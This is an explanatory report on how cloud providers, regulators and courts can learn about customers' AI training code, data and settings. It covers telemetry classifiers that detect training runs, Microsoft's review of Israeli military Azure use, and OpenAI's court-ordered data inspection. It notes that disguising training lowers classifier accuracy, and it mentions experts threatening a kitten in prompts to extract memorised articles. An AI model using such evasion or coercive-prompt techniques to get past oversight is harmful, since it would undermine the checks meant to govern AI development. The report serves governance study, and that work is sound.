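# Special access to customer code, data and hyperparameters in cloud AI computing: designs and trade-offs

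## What a cloud provider can see, and what inspection would add

Special access in cloud AI computing is any arrangement that lets someone other than the customer learn something about the customer's code, training data or hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training, such as model size and learning rate). The customer is the company or person who rents the computing, and the compute provider is the company that rents out the chips and data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A provider knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, but by design it does not see the contents of their work, and some AI rules depend on those contents. Courts have ordered this kind of access in lawsuits, European law gives a regulator a right to it, and researchers have designed ways to check a single fact about files without revealing them.

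Much AI work runs on machines that the developer does not own. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) asked what cloud providers already know, and what they could check for a regulator without reading their customers' files. They interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small ones.

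### Who controls which layer

A data centre built for AI holds many servers, each combining general-purpose processors with several accelerators, which are chips designed to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Fast links join the servers into a cluster, and customers send it workloads over the internet. A workload is one computing job, such as training a model on a dataset or running a finished model to answer its users, which is called inference.

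The provider is responsible for the premises, the network, and the hardware with its built-in software. The customer is responsible for its own code and data and decides which of its staff can log in. The exact division depends on the rental. Often the provider installs a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones and keeps the tenants apart, and the customer controls what happens inside its virtual server. A customer big enough to fill whole servers can instead rent them "bare metal" and run all the software itself, while the provider still looks after the building, the machines and the network.

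"By design" therefore covers two rather different situations. On an ordinary virtual server the provider could look if it chose to, because the hypervisor manages the memory of the machines above it and can read that memory, as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out. Contracts, internal rules and logs of employee access hold the provider back. On bare metal it has no software of its own on the server to look with. (The "TEEs" of her title are trusted execution environments, parts of a chip that hide code and data even from the machine's operator.)

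### Five kinds of information

Heim and colleagues sort what a provider might know about a customer into five kinds.

| Kind of information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Chips requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
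| Cluster-level data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level data | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do, with existing tools | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload contents | Code, data, hyperparameters | No | Providers have no means of checking |

The first four rows are usage metadata, which a provider records without opening any content. They are less separate from the fifth row than the table suggests, because fine enough measurements can reveal content. Heim and colleagues warn that some node-level measurements could expose details of a customer's data, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a model's architecture, and even users' text, from physical traces of a running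 chip.

A provider might attempt four verification tasks with this information. It can check who the customer is, which Heim and colleagues call identity verification. It can work out what type of job is running (workload classification) and how many operations the job uses (compute accounting). The fourth task, detailed workload verification, means checking facts about the particular code, data or settings. Heim and colleagues judged the first three feasible or likely feasible in 2024, and the fourth impossible unless the provider looks directly at customer code or data.

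How well a cloud provider can identify its customers depends partly on how much effort it makes. Names, addresses and payment cards are easy to fake, but few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider can realistically investigate each of them much as a bank investigates a high-risk client.

### How well metadata identifies training

Training produces a regular pattern in the data. In every cycle, the chips pass a batch of examples through the model, work out how each of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) should change, exchange results with one another and apply the update. Power draw rises and falls with the cycle, about once a second in a large run. Inference has no such pattern because requests arrive when users send them.

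In 2024, Heim and colleagues could cite a 2022 study that distinguished AI workloads of ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy, using records from a computing cluster at MIT. They doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers in such studies had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations. An error rate of 5 per cent could also be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

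*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports higher accuracy than earlier work, in a broader test. Its classifier uses once-a-second readings from nine counters that Nvidia chips always keep, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to code, data or hyperparameters. Disguising the training lowered accuracy, to between 43 and 87 per cent for the disguises that were hardest to detect.

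Even when customers don't disguise their work, most of the classifier's flags can be false if training is rare. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. If a provider screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, it flags 99 of those and about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three in four flags are false. The provider can reduce false flags by first excluding customers too small to matter. It can also raise the score at which the classifier flags a job, though it will then miss more training. Heim and colleagues proposed asking large customers to declare what they are running and following up where the classifier is unsure, which seems a sensible way to use a tool with these error rates.

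The 98.2 per cent figure also depends on the counter readings being genuine. On a virtual server, the customer does not control the underlying machine, so the provider can read the counters itself. On a bare-metal server, the customer runs all the software, including whatever reports the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari say that a deployed system would need hardware protection against forged values.

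Two other studies do not use the counters, which matters most when the provider is under suspicion. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and sorted training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models new to the classifier. They have not yet shown that the method works on other chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead uses the power supply of a whole facility, and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with 1 per cent false alarms. Its power data were simulated, and because the method detects a regular cycle, any other load with a similar cycle also triggers it.

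### Counting operations

Compute accounting is the most mechanical of the four tasks. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed the chips achieve in practice. Billing records show the number of chips and the hours. The provider either assumes a utilisation or estimates it from chip counters, memory traffic or power use.

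A threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes a good example, because the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked) used it to decide which training runs developers had to report. Heim and colleagues state that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach it in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The steps are these:

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds.
- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds = 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, sustained.
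- 1.29 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 0.34 = 3.78 × 10¹⁹ operations a second of top speed.
- 3.78 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip = about 38,000 chips.

The answers differ at the last step, which depends on the speed of each chip. Heim and colleagues give no speed per chip, but their 60,000 implies about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the faster version of the chip, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros. Without the shortcut the speed is half that, close to 10¹⁵. The slower version, on a plug-in card, reaches about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ on the same basis, which would bring the answer to 50,000. Neither speed gives 60,000. At 10¹⁵ a second, 60,000 chips would reach the threshold in 57 days, or in 90 days at 21 per cent utilisation, so Heim and colleagues may have allowed for some further loss that they do not mention.

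The choice of calculation method would matter to a customer near the reporting threshold. A customer using 45,000 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation performs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by one method and 7.5 × 10²⁵ by the other, and would have to report only under the first. Without an estimate of utilisation, billing records give only an upper limit on the number of operations. At full speed, about 13,000 chips would reach the threshold in the same period.

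Heim and colleagues expected that few customers of any one provider could reach such a threshold, which would make compute accounting a convenient first filter. That filter has probably also become coarser as the supply of compute has grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's operating stock at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 420 simultaneous runs of 38,000 chips.

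### A question that metadata cannot settle

One question is whether a customer trained a model mainly on biological sequence data, which are long strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins. The worry is that such a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The 2023 order included special reporting duties for models trained primarily on such data, but specified no method for checking the reports.

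Metadata offers at most hints about whether a model processes text or biological data. The customer may be a drug company, or the network logs may record large downloads from a public gene archive, but neither fact is evidence about a particular model. The chips perform much the same matrix multiplications whether the numbers represent English words or amino acids, so two runs of equal size should look nearly alike in power, memory and network records. The classifiers of 2026 sort workloads only into training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

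Someone with access to the contents could answer the question much better, though each part gives only some of the answer. For example, a hypothetical customer might store nine terabytes of English text and one terabyte of protein sequences.

An inspector would naturally start by opening the data files, and might immediately recognise protein sequences and find that they make up a tenth of the total. But that share doesn't show how much the sequences are used in training, which could be very little or a great deal.

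The code shows which folders the training program reads and how it splits their contents into tokens, the small units that a model processes. A routine that turns each letter of a protein into one token is a strong sign of biological work. But if the program simply reads "folder A" and "folder B", the code alone does not reveal what they hold.

The hyperparameters set the proportions of each kind of data used in training. For example, they might specify 100,000 steps, with 4,096 passages per batch, 8,192 tokens per passage and 60 per cent of each batch drawn from folder B. The run would then process about 3.4 trillion tokens, of which 2 trillion come from B. If B holds the proteins, at one letter per token, the program reads them about twice and never reaches the end of the English text. The model is then trained mainly on proteins, even though the dataset is nine-tenths English, and an inspector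 needs all three of the code, data and hyperparameters to find this out.

Even then, the rule has to define "mainly", because counting tokens processed gives the opposite answer here from counting bytes stored. The inspector also has to know that these files and settings produced this model, and that the customer did not start from an older model with a different history.

### Why the provider should not simply look

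The simplest way to get such answers would be to let the provider read everything, which Heim and colleagues call "not acceptable". Their immediate reason is that providers currently do not open customer data without permission unless the health of the cluster requires it or the law compels them, and they audit their own employees' access. This argument is fairly weak on its own, since a new law could require providers to open the data.

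Heim and colleagues give stronger reasons against inspection elsewhere in the paper. A developer's weights, algorithms and training data are very valuable to thieves, including state-backed ones, and each additional person with access creates another way to steal them. Governments might also misuse the access. The paper cites China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the state, and a 2022 case in which the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Foreign customers who expect such misuse will rent elsewhere, leaving the country that requires inspection with less visibility than before. Privacy law would also apply if the files contained personal data.

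A different problem arises when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Inspecting the files then poses little risk to confidentiality, but the provider has a strong incentive to report that nothing is wrong. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

### Commitments, and three tests for a declaration

The remaining option is for the customer to prove something about the contents without handing them over. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls the party whose compliance is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In a cloud, the prover is usually the customer, and the verifier may be the provider, a regulator or an auditor. When the provider's compliance is in question, the provider is the prover.

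Most technical designs start from a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. If one letter of the file changes, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct two files with the same string. A customer who publishes the hash of a dataset makes a commitment to that dataset, which keeps it private but prevents the customer from swapping it unnoticed. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the company that does the training posts its commitments before a random draw decides which parts of the run to examine.

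For large datasets, the customer can hash each piece separately, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the customer reveal one piece out of a million and show that it belongs to the committed set by supplying about twenty hashes, while keeping the other pieces secret.

A commitment shows that a file has not changed since the commitment was made, but gives no evidence of what the file contains or whether a training run ever used it. The training platform can instead record which files a run used. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs the customer's job and signs the hashes of the dataset, the model and the results, so that a verifier can later compare the files with the record. So far it handles only classification and regression on tables and images. Gloria Z warns that a hashing scheme can also fail if its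 rules do not fix the order in which a model's weights enter the hash, because someone could then prepare two models with different behaviour and the same hash.

She also sets out three tests for what a prover declares. In her example, a company with 10,000 GPUs declares that it runs only inference on certain approved models, and keeps a log of which model turned which input into which output, with hashes in place of the raw data. The log passes the accuracy test if its entries are true, the policy adherence test if the declared work obeys the rule, and the completeness test if nothing is missing.

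For the biological question, accuracy means that the declared dataset and settings produced the model. Policy adherence means that sequences make up less than half of what the model learned from. A person or a trusted program has to examine the data to establish this, because a hash alone is not enough. Completeness means that there was no second, undeclared run, and usage metadata is relevant here. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a wider form of compute accounting, in which the operations of all declared workloads must add up to the full capacity of the data centre, with idle chips counted as idle.

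The sum has to be very exact. Gloria Z supposes that the company holds back 1 per cent of its 10,000 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those 100 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in 116 days (10⁷ seconds). A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, sets its strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Accounts that balance only to within 5 per cent would not reveal the missing chips.

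## Microsoft's 2025 review of Israeli military accounts, done without opening customer content

In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud to store the phone calls of Palestinian civilians, which its terms of service forbid. The investigators used the company's own records, including usage metadata, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft then cut off part of the customer's service. The case shows some of what a provider can do without reading customer content.

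### The allegation

Early in 2025, The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. In response, Microsoft (2025) reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said that it cannot see how customers use Microsoft software on their own machines, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

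A much more specific allegation followed on 6 August. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, had since 2022 used a separate area of Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian mobile calls a day. Sources in the unit said that officers consulted the recordings when they planned airstrikes, while several sources insisted that the system had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

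According to the leaked files, Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The Guardian equated this to about 200 million hours of audio, which implies roughly 128 kilobits a second, closer to the rate for music than for speech. At the 64 kilobits a second of a standard digital phone line, the same space could hold twice as many hours of calls, but the storage total does not show how much of the data, if any, was audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200 rather than other units.

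A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Guardian reported, however, that Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence, such as audio files, and that some staff in Israel appear to have known the purpose. The Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data.

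### What the reviewers used

On 15 August Microsoft opened a new review under the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an outside consultancy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, sent to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had followed two principles. The first was that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The second was that it respects its customers' privacy, which in this type of investigation means not accessing their content.

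These principles conflict. Whether files come from mass surveillance depends on their content, so the reviewers had to infer it without opening the files. Smith listed financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages among the records they used. A reviewer can learn quite a lot about content from such records, even if they include none of it. For example, an invoice might show that a customer bought transcription or translation, and an engineer's email might mention what the customer wanted to store.

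The reviewers found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's reporting. Smith cited the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, but gave no figures for either. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that a senior executive had told the ministry of the decision late the week before, and that the military kept its access to other Microsoft services.

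Smith also thanked The Guardian, writing that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He did not mention encryption, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was technically able to read the files.

### Where the data went

Most of the recordings had probably been moved before Microsoft acted. Sources told The Guardian that the store had held up to 8,000 terabytes, according to an article reproduced in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and before Covington's review began. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

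Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a steady 106 gigabits a second, which would show in a cloud provider's ordinary network records. Yet when Microsoft later mentioned the planned move, it cited public reporting.

The new cloud might also be harder for outsiders to reach. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel under their Nimbus contract with the Israeli government. This was meant to keep government and security data away from foreign regulators, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes an earlier warning from Israel's Justice Ministry that lawsuits abroad could force cloud providers to hand over stored data if someone suspected its use in human rights violations.

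Some recordings seem to have remained in Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported on filings in the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. The evidence includes six phone recordings from Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. A Shin Bet representative wrote that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defence has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies. If the filing is accurate, the block also cut off access to material that may have had a legitimate use, which Microsoft could not have sorted from the rest without opening it.

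### What Microsoft changed afterwards

Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. The company says that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and that neither Microsoft, Covington nor the consultants had ever opened the ministry's content. It also says that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

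The follow-up has five parts:

- a more effective human rights check before Microsoft signs national-security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its use policies as political conditions change;
- more guidance for staff on those policies and on when to raise a question;
- more ways for staff to report concerns, including a channel that accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches of its policies on developing and deploying its technology.

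All five concern contracts, policies and employees, and none gives Microsoft a new way to check what a customer has stored. Shortly before the summary appeared, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's full findings, but the summary did not meet that request.

### When a provider may open customer content

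Microsoft's decision not to open customer content is close to normal practice among the large providers. In its June 2026 customer agreement, Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises to access customer content only as far as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises to notify the customer of such an order unless the law forbids that.

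The agreement contains no separate exception for checking whether a customer obeys the rules. But AWS can suspend a customer immediately on notice if it "reasonably" determines that the customer is in material breach or that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability. Amazon therefore needs much less evidence to suspend a customer than a court would need to convict one, and its terms allow it to do so without seeing the content.

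Lisa Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, compared the terms of the three largest providers. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and gives data to governments only through a valid legal process, such as a subpoena or court order. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, in line with its agreement with the customer and the law. Amazon and Google also prohibit illegal and harmful uses in separate policies, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. It is rather unclear how a provider should investigate a violation that consists entirely of content when its contract bars it from viewing that content.

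All three companies let customers encrypt stored data, and a customer who keeps the keys can prevent the provider from reading it. They also sell confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. If a customer uses both, a contract allowing inspection would achieve little, because the provider would see only encrypted data.

### Asking the customer first

Engineers sometimes do need to see customer data to repair a fault. Several products let the customer decide each time. In Customer Lockbox for Azure, as Microsoft described it in 2025, the process runs as follows:

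1. The customer reports a problem, and a Microsoft support engineer tries to fix it with standard tools and the data that the service itself generates.
2. If that fails, the engineer asks an internal system for temporary extra permissions. The system considers how much the engineer wants to reach and how the engineer has logged in, and may require a Microsoft manager's approval.
3. If the work requires direct access to customer data, Lockbox emails the people whom the customer has designated as approvers.
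4. An approver can read the original support ticket and then approves or denies the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.
5. Approval lasts for a stated period, and Azure logs the request and the decision for later audits.

Wes Miller (2026), an analyst of Microsoft's products, writes that the service costs nothing extra for customers with an Azure support plan, but warns that too many requests can tire the approvers. According to Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026), a post on a blog about Microsoft software, 42 Azure services support the service.

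Google's Access Approval works on the same principle. When Google staff ask to access a customer's data, Google notifies the customer, and the staff wait for approval. A companion service, Access Transparency, logs what staff did and why. Amazon has focused on removing the need for such requests. Lu describes an Amazon system whose operators can do maintenance only through a small set of commands, none of which can access customer data.

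Such products protect an honest customer from a careless or dishonest employee of the provider. They are little use against a dishonest customer, who would deny the request. Legal demands from outside bypass Lockbox, and so do emergencies, a category in which Microsoft includes investigating "a security or abuse incident". The emergency exception only means that Microsoft need not ask through Lockbox. Whether its staff may open the files in an account such as Unit 8200's still depends on the contract and on company policy, and in this case Microsoft decided that they may not.

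### Monitoring of hosted AI models

Providers do read some customer content, in services where customers send text to a model the provider runs. The provider's machines have to process the text anyway, so the provider can screen it for abuse with little extra work. The details change often, and by 2026 may differ between models.

In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on Azure described filters that checked each prompt and answer, and separate monitoring for patterns of misuse over time. Microsoft could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days for this monitoring. If the software flagged a customer, authorised employees could read the flagged text after a manager approved their access. Google had a similar system for its Gemini models. Amazon said that abuse detection in Bedrock, its hosted-model service, was fully automatic, with no human reading.

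Microsoft let eligible customers apply for an exemption called "modified abuse monitoring", under which it neither stored their prompts for review nor let its staff read them. Google exempted many customers who paid by invoice, as larger organisations usually do. There are good reasons for these exemptions, since a hospital or bank may be unable to let outsiders read its records. But they favour large institutions with sensitive data, including military intelligence agencies.

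Such monitoring also covers only what passes through the hosted model, not audio files in cloud storage or a customer's own model running on rented chips. It could have been relevant to the Israeli case only if the unit had sent material to a monitored service. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) mentions the military's massive use of AI translation, but Microsoft has not said that abuse monitoring contributed to its findings.

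### Was the evidence enough?

Reviewing its own records was probably enough for the decision Microsoft had to make. Within fifty days of The Guardian's report, the company had found support for the allegation and disabled services, without a court order or a search of anyone's files. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes the episode as a sign that private companies can operate "kill switches" on state surveillance. Leaving the files unopened also avoided intruding again on the civilians whose private conversations they reportedly contained.

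The method looks weak at detecting breaches. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, Microsoft had found no breach. In September it found evidence of one in broadly similar records. The May review had concentrated on whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which may explain part of the difference. But by September the reporters had told Microsoft which unit to look at, in which country, and what kind of data to expect. Metadata helped confirm their story, but there is no sign that it would have led Microsoft to the breach by itself, since a large military customer is not suspicious merely for storing thousands of terabytes.

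Microsoft may not have needed to read files to learn what the unit was storing. If The Guardian's sources are right, some employees already knew that the unit was storing audio, but the information never reached anyone who would act on it. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. If poor internal reporting was the problem, better reporting channels for staff would be a sensible remedy and cheaper than inspection, but they would not help when a customer tells the provider's staff nothing.

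The extent of the misuse is still unknown. The Decoder notes that nobody examined the military data, so the review could not establish what Azure held or how officers used it. Covington's findings support "elements" of the reporting, and Microsoft has not said publicly which elements remain unproven. Opening the files quickly would have revealed more, but an inspector who started on 15 August might have found the storage nearly empty, while the billing history would still have been there.

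Microsoft also had to judge how far the misuse spread beyond the accounts it disabled. The company would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the same work to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

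## Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's training data and chat logs

In a group of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts inspected the company's files under rules that a court approved. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They allege that the companies copied millions of articles to train AI models, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles for its users. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission.

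The publishers inspected OpenAI as the owner of the data, not as a cloud customer. Each side in a US civil case can demand relevant evidence that the other controls, and no cloud provider had to give access. Much of the arrangement would still carry over to a cloud. In both settings, an outsider needs to learn a fact about secret files, the owner fears a leak, and someone has to decide which tools the outsider may use and what they may take away. The main difference is that OpenAI ran the machines the inspectors used, whereas in a cloud another company could run them.

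### A locked room in San Francisco

In February 2024 the Times asked for documents showing how OpenAI had used its articles in training. At a hearing on 12 September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the training datasets efficiently, according to a later motion that the publishers filed jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026). OpenAI instead offered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops where the publishers could search for themselves. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence, asked why it would be more efficient for the publishers to do the searching, but ordered OpenAI to set up the room.

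The detailed terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), which the parties negotiated and Wang approved on 4 October. Each visitor signs a confidentiality agreement, and the publishers give OpenAI the visitor's name five business days ahead. Visitors show government photo identification and sign a log on entering and leaving. The laptop inside connects only to a computer that holds the training data. A file on it lists the datasets and briefly explains how to search them.

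| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hours | 8.30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days; with notice, automated searches can run day and night |
| Software | Inspectors supply licensed tools seven days ahead, and OpenAI must have a reasonable ground to refuse them |
| Devices | No phones, cameras or drives, except to copy notes at the end of the day while OpenAI supervises |
| Notes | Counts of matches, file sizes and names of items, but no training data and no encryption |
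| Observation | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying |

Taking text out of the room is slower. Inspectors save the passages they want, with file names and line numbers, in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then has seven business days to deliver the passages or object. If it objects, the two sides must talk within three business days, and after that the publishers can go to the judge. An inspector can therefore leave each evening with the number of Times articles found, but without any of their text. That count mostly answers the question of how much OpenAI copied.

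The same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets only outside lawyers, experts who sign an undertaking, court staff and up to five of a company's own lawyers read the most sensitive material. These in-house lawyers may not take part in business or editorial decisions that could draw on the material. The parties relaxed the restriction for some of Microsoft's documents, which four named Times executives may read unless the documents concern licensing deals. Source code falls under a separate order. In a later case against the AI search company Perplexity, the *Dow Jones v Perplexity Source Code Protocol* (2026) protects "data definitions" as well as code.

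The publishers' experts also tested the model by sending prompts to OpenAI's services. OpenAI (2025) complained that they had used absurd tactics, such as threatening to kill a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. Such tests can prove that a model has memorised an article but not that ordinary users receive one, which is largely why the publishers also wanted records of real chats.

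Similar arrangements now cover other AI companies. Anthropic agreed to one in a case brought by authors, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). The New York court's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), which applies to Microsoft, repeats OpenAI's protocol almost word for word. Microsoft's protocol covers only data used in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, because Microsoft says it took no part in the other stages. The publishers reserved the right to challenge that claim, but for now the scope of the inspection depends on Microsoft's own account of its role.

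### Lost searches

On 2 November 2024 the publishers told the court that they had faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection, and that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they supplied and had shut down searches in progress. On 20 November they reported that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the virtual machines set aside for them.

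OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the setup of one machine, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. According to OpenAI, the Times was wrongly using that drive to store its searches and only had to run them again. Both sides agree that the publishers had to redo work, but they disagree about whose mistake it was. Such a loss was likely to be damaging because the rules kept the inspectors' working files on a machine that OpenAI administered.

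After this the publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

### Searches OpenAI had already run

The argument for the room depended on OpenAI being unable to search its own data quickly. The publishers now say OpenAI could do this and already had. They cite Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort related to regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training text nearly word for word. They first saw the name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email, and asked about Giraffe's datasets in February 2025. OpenAI answered that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for. In June 2025, nine months after the hearing, it handed over some of the datasets.

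The publishers got fuller answers in April 2026, when they questioned OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, for a second time. Wang had ordered the second session after finding that objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first. News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had built tools to find their articles in the training data and to strip personal details from chats. They also say it had gathered 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023, six months before the Times sued.

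Much of the testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders can't judge how far it contradicts what OpenAI said earlier. Some of it may be consistent with those statements. OpenAI told the court that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, and a tool that works on 78 million prepared chats might well fail on tens of billions in compressed storage. Its lawyers also said that Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers', though a closely related one. OpenAI's September 2024 statement about its training data is harder to explain if the company had already searched that data for the publishers' articles.

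OpenAI opposed handing over the 78 million chats, partly on privacy grounds. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began to block regurgitated text. In May OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million chats had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI either hid the dataset there or did not know that it was there. If the dataset was there, the inspectors had access to it for a year without recognising it, because they depended on OpenAI to tell them what each dataset was.

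### A sample of 20 million chats

The dispute over chat logs began with OpenAI's normal practice of erasing a chat within 30 days if the user deletes it or chose the "Temporary Chat" setting. The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall are more likely to delete their chats. The May 2025 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete.

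OpenAI objected that the publishers had no evidence for their theory, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. OpenAI had to keep newly deleted chats until the autumn, when the two sides agreed to end the requirement, except for listed web domains, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

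The parties also had to decide how many chats the publishers could examine. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted this as a first step. Andrew Lee writes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) that the 20 million chats are 0.5 per cent of the logs OpenAI has kept. But he also says there are tens of billions of logs, which would make the share 0.2 per cent or less.

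A random sample of this size can detect quite rare events. Suppose that one chat in a million reproduces a publisher's article. A sample of 20 million chats would contain about 20 examples, give or take four or five, and a sample of 120 million would contain about 120, give or take 11. If the smaller sample contained none, the true rate would very probably be below 3 in 20 million, which would still allow up to 4,500 chats with copied articles among 30 billion.

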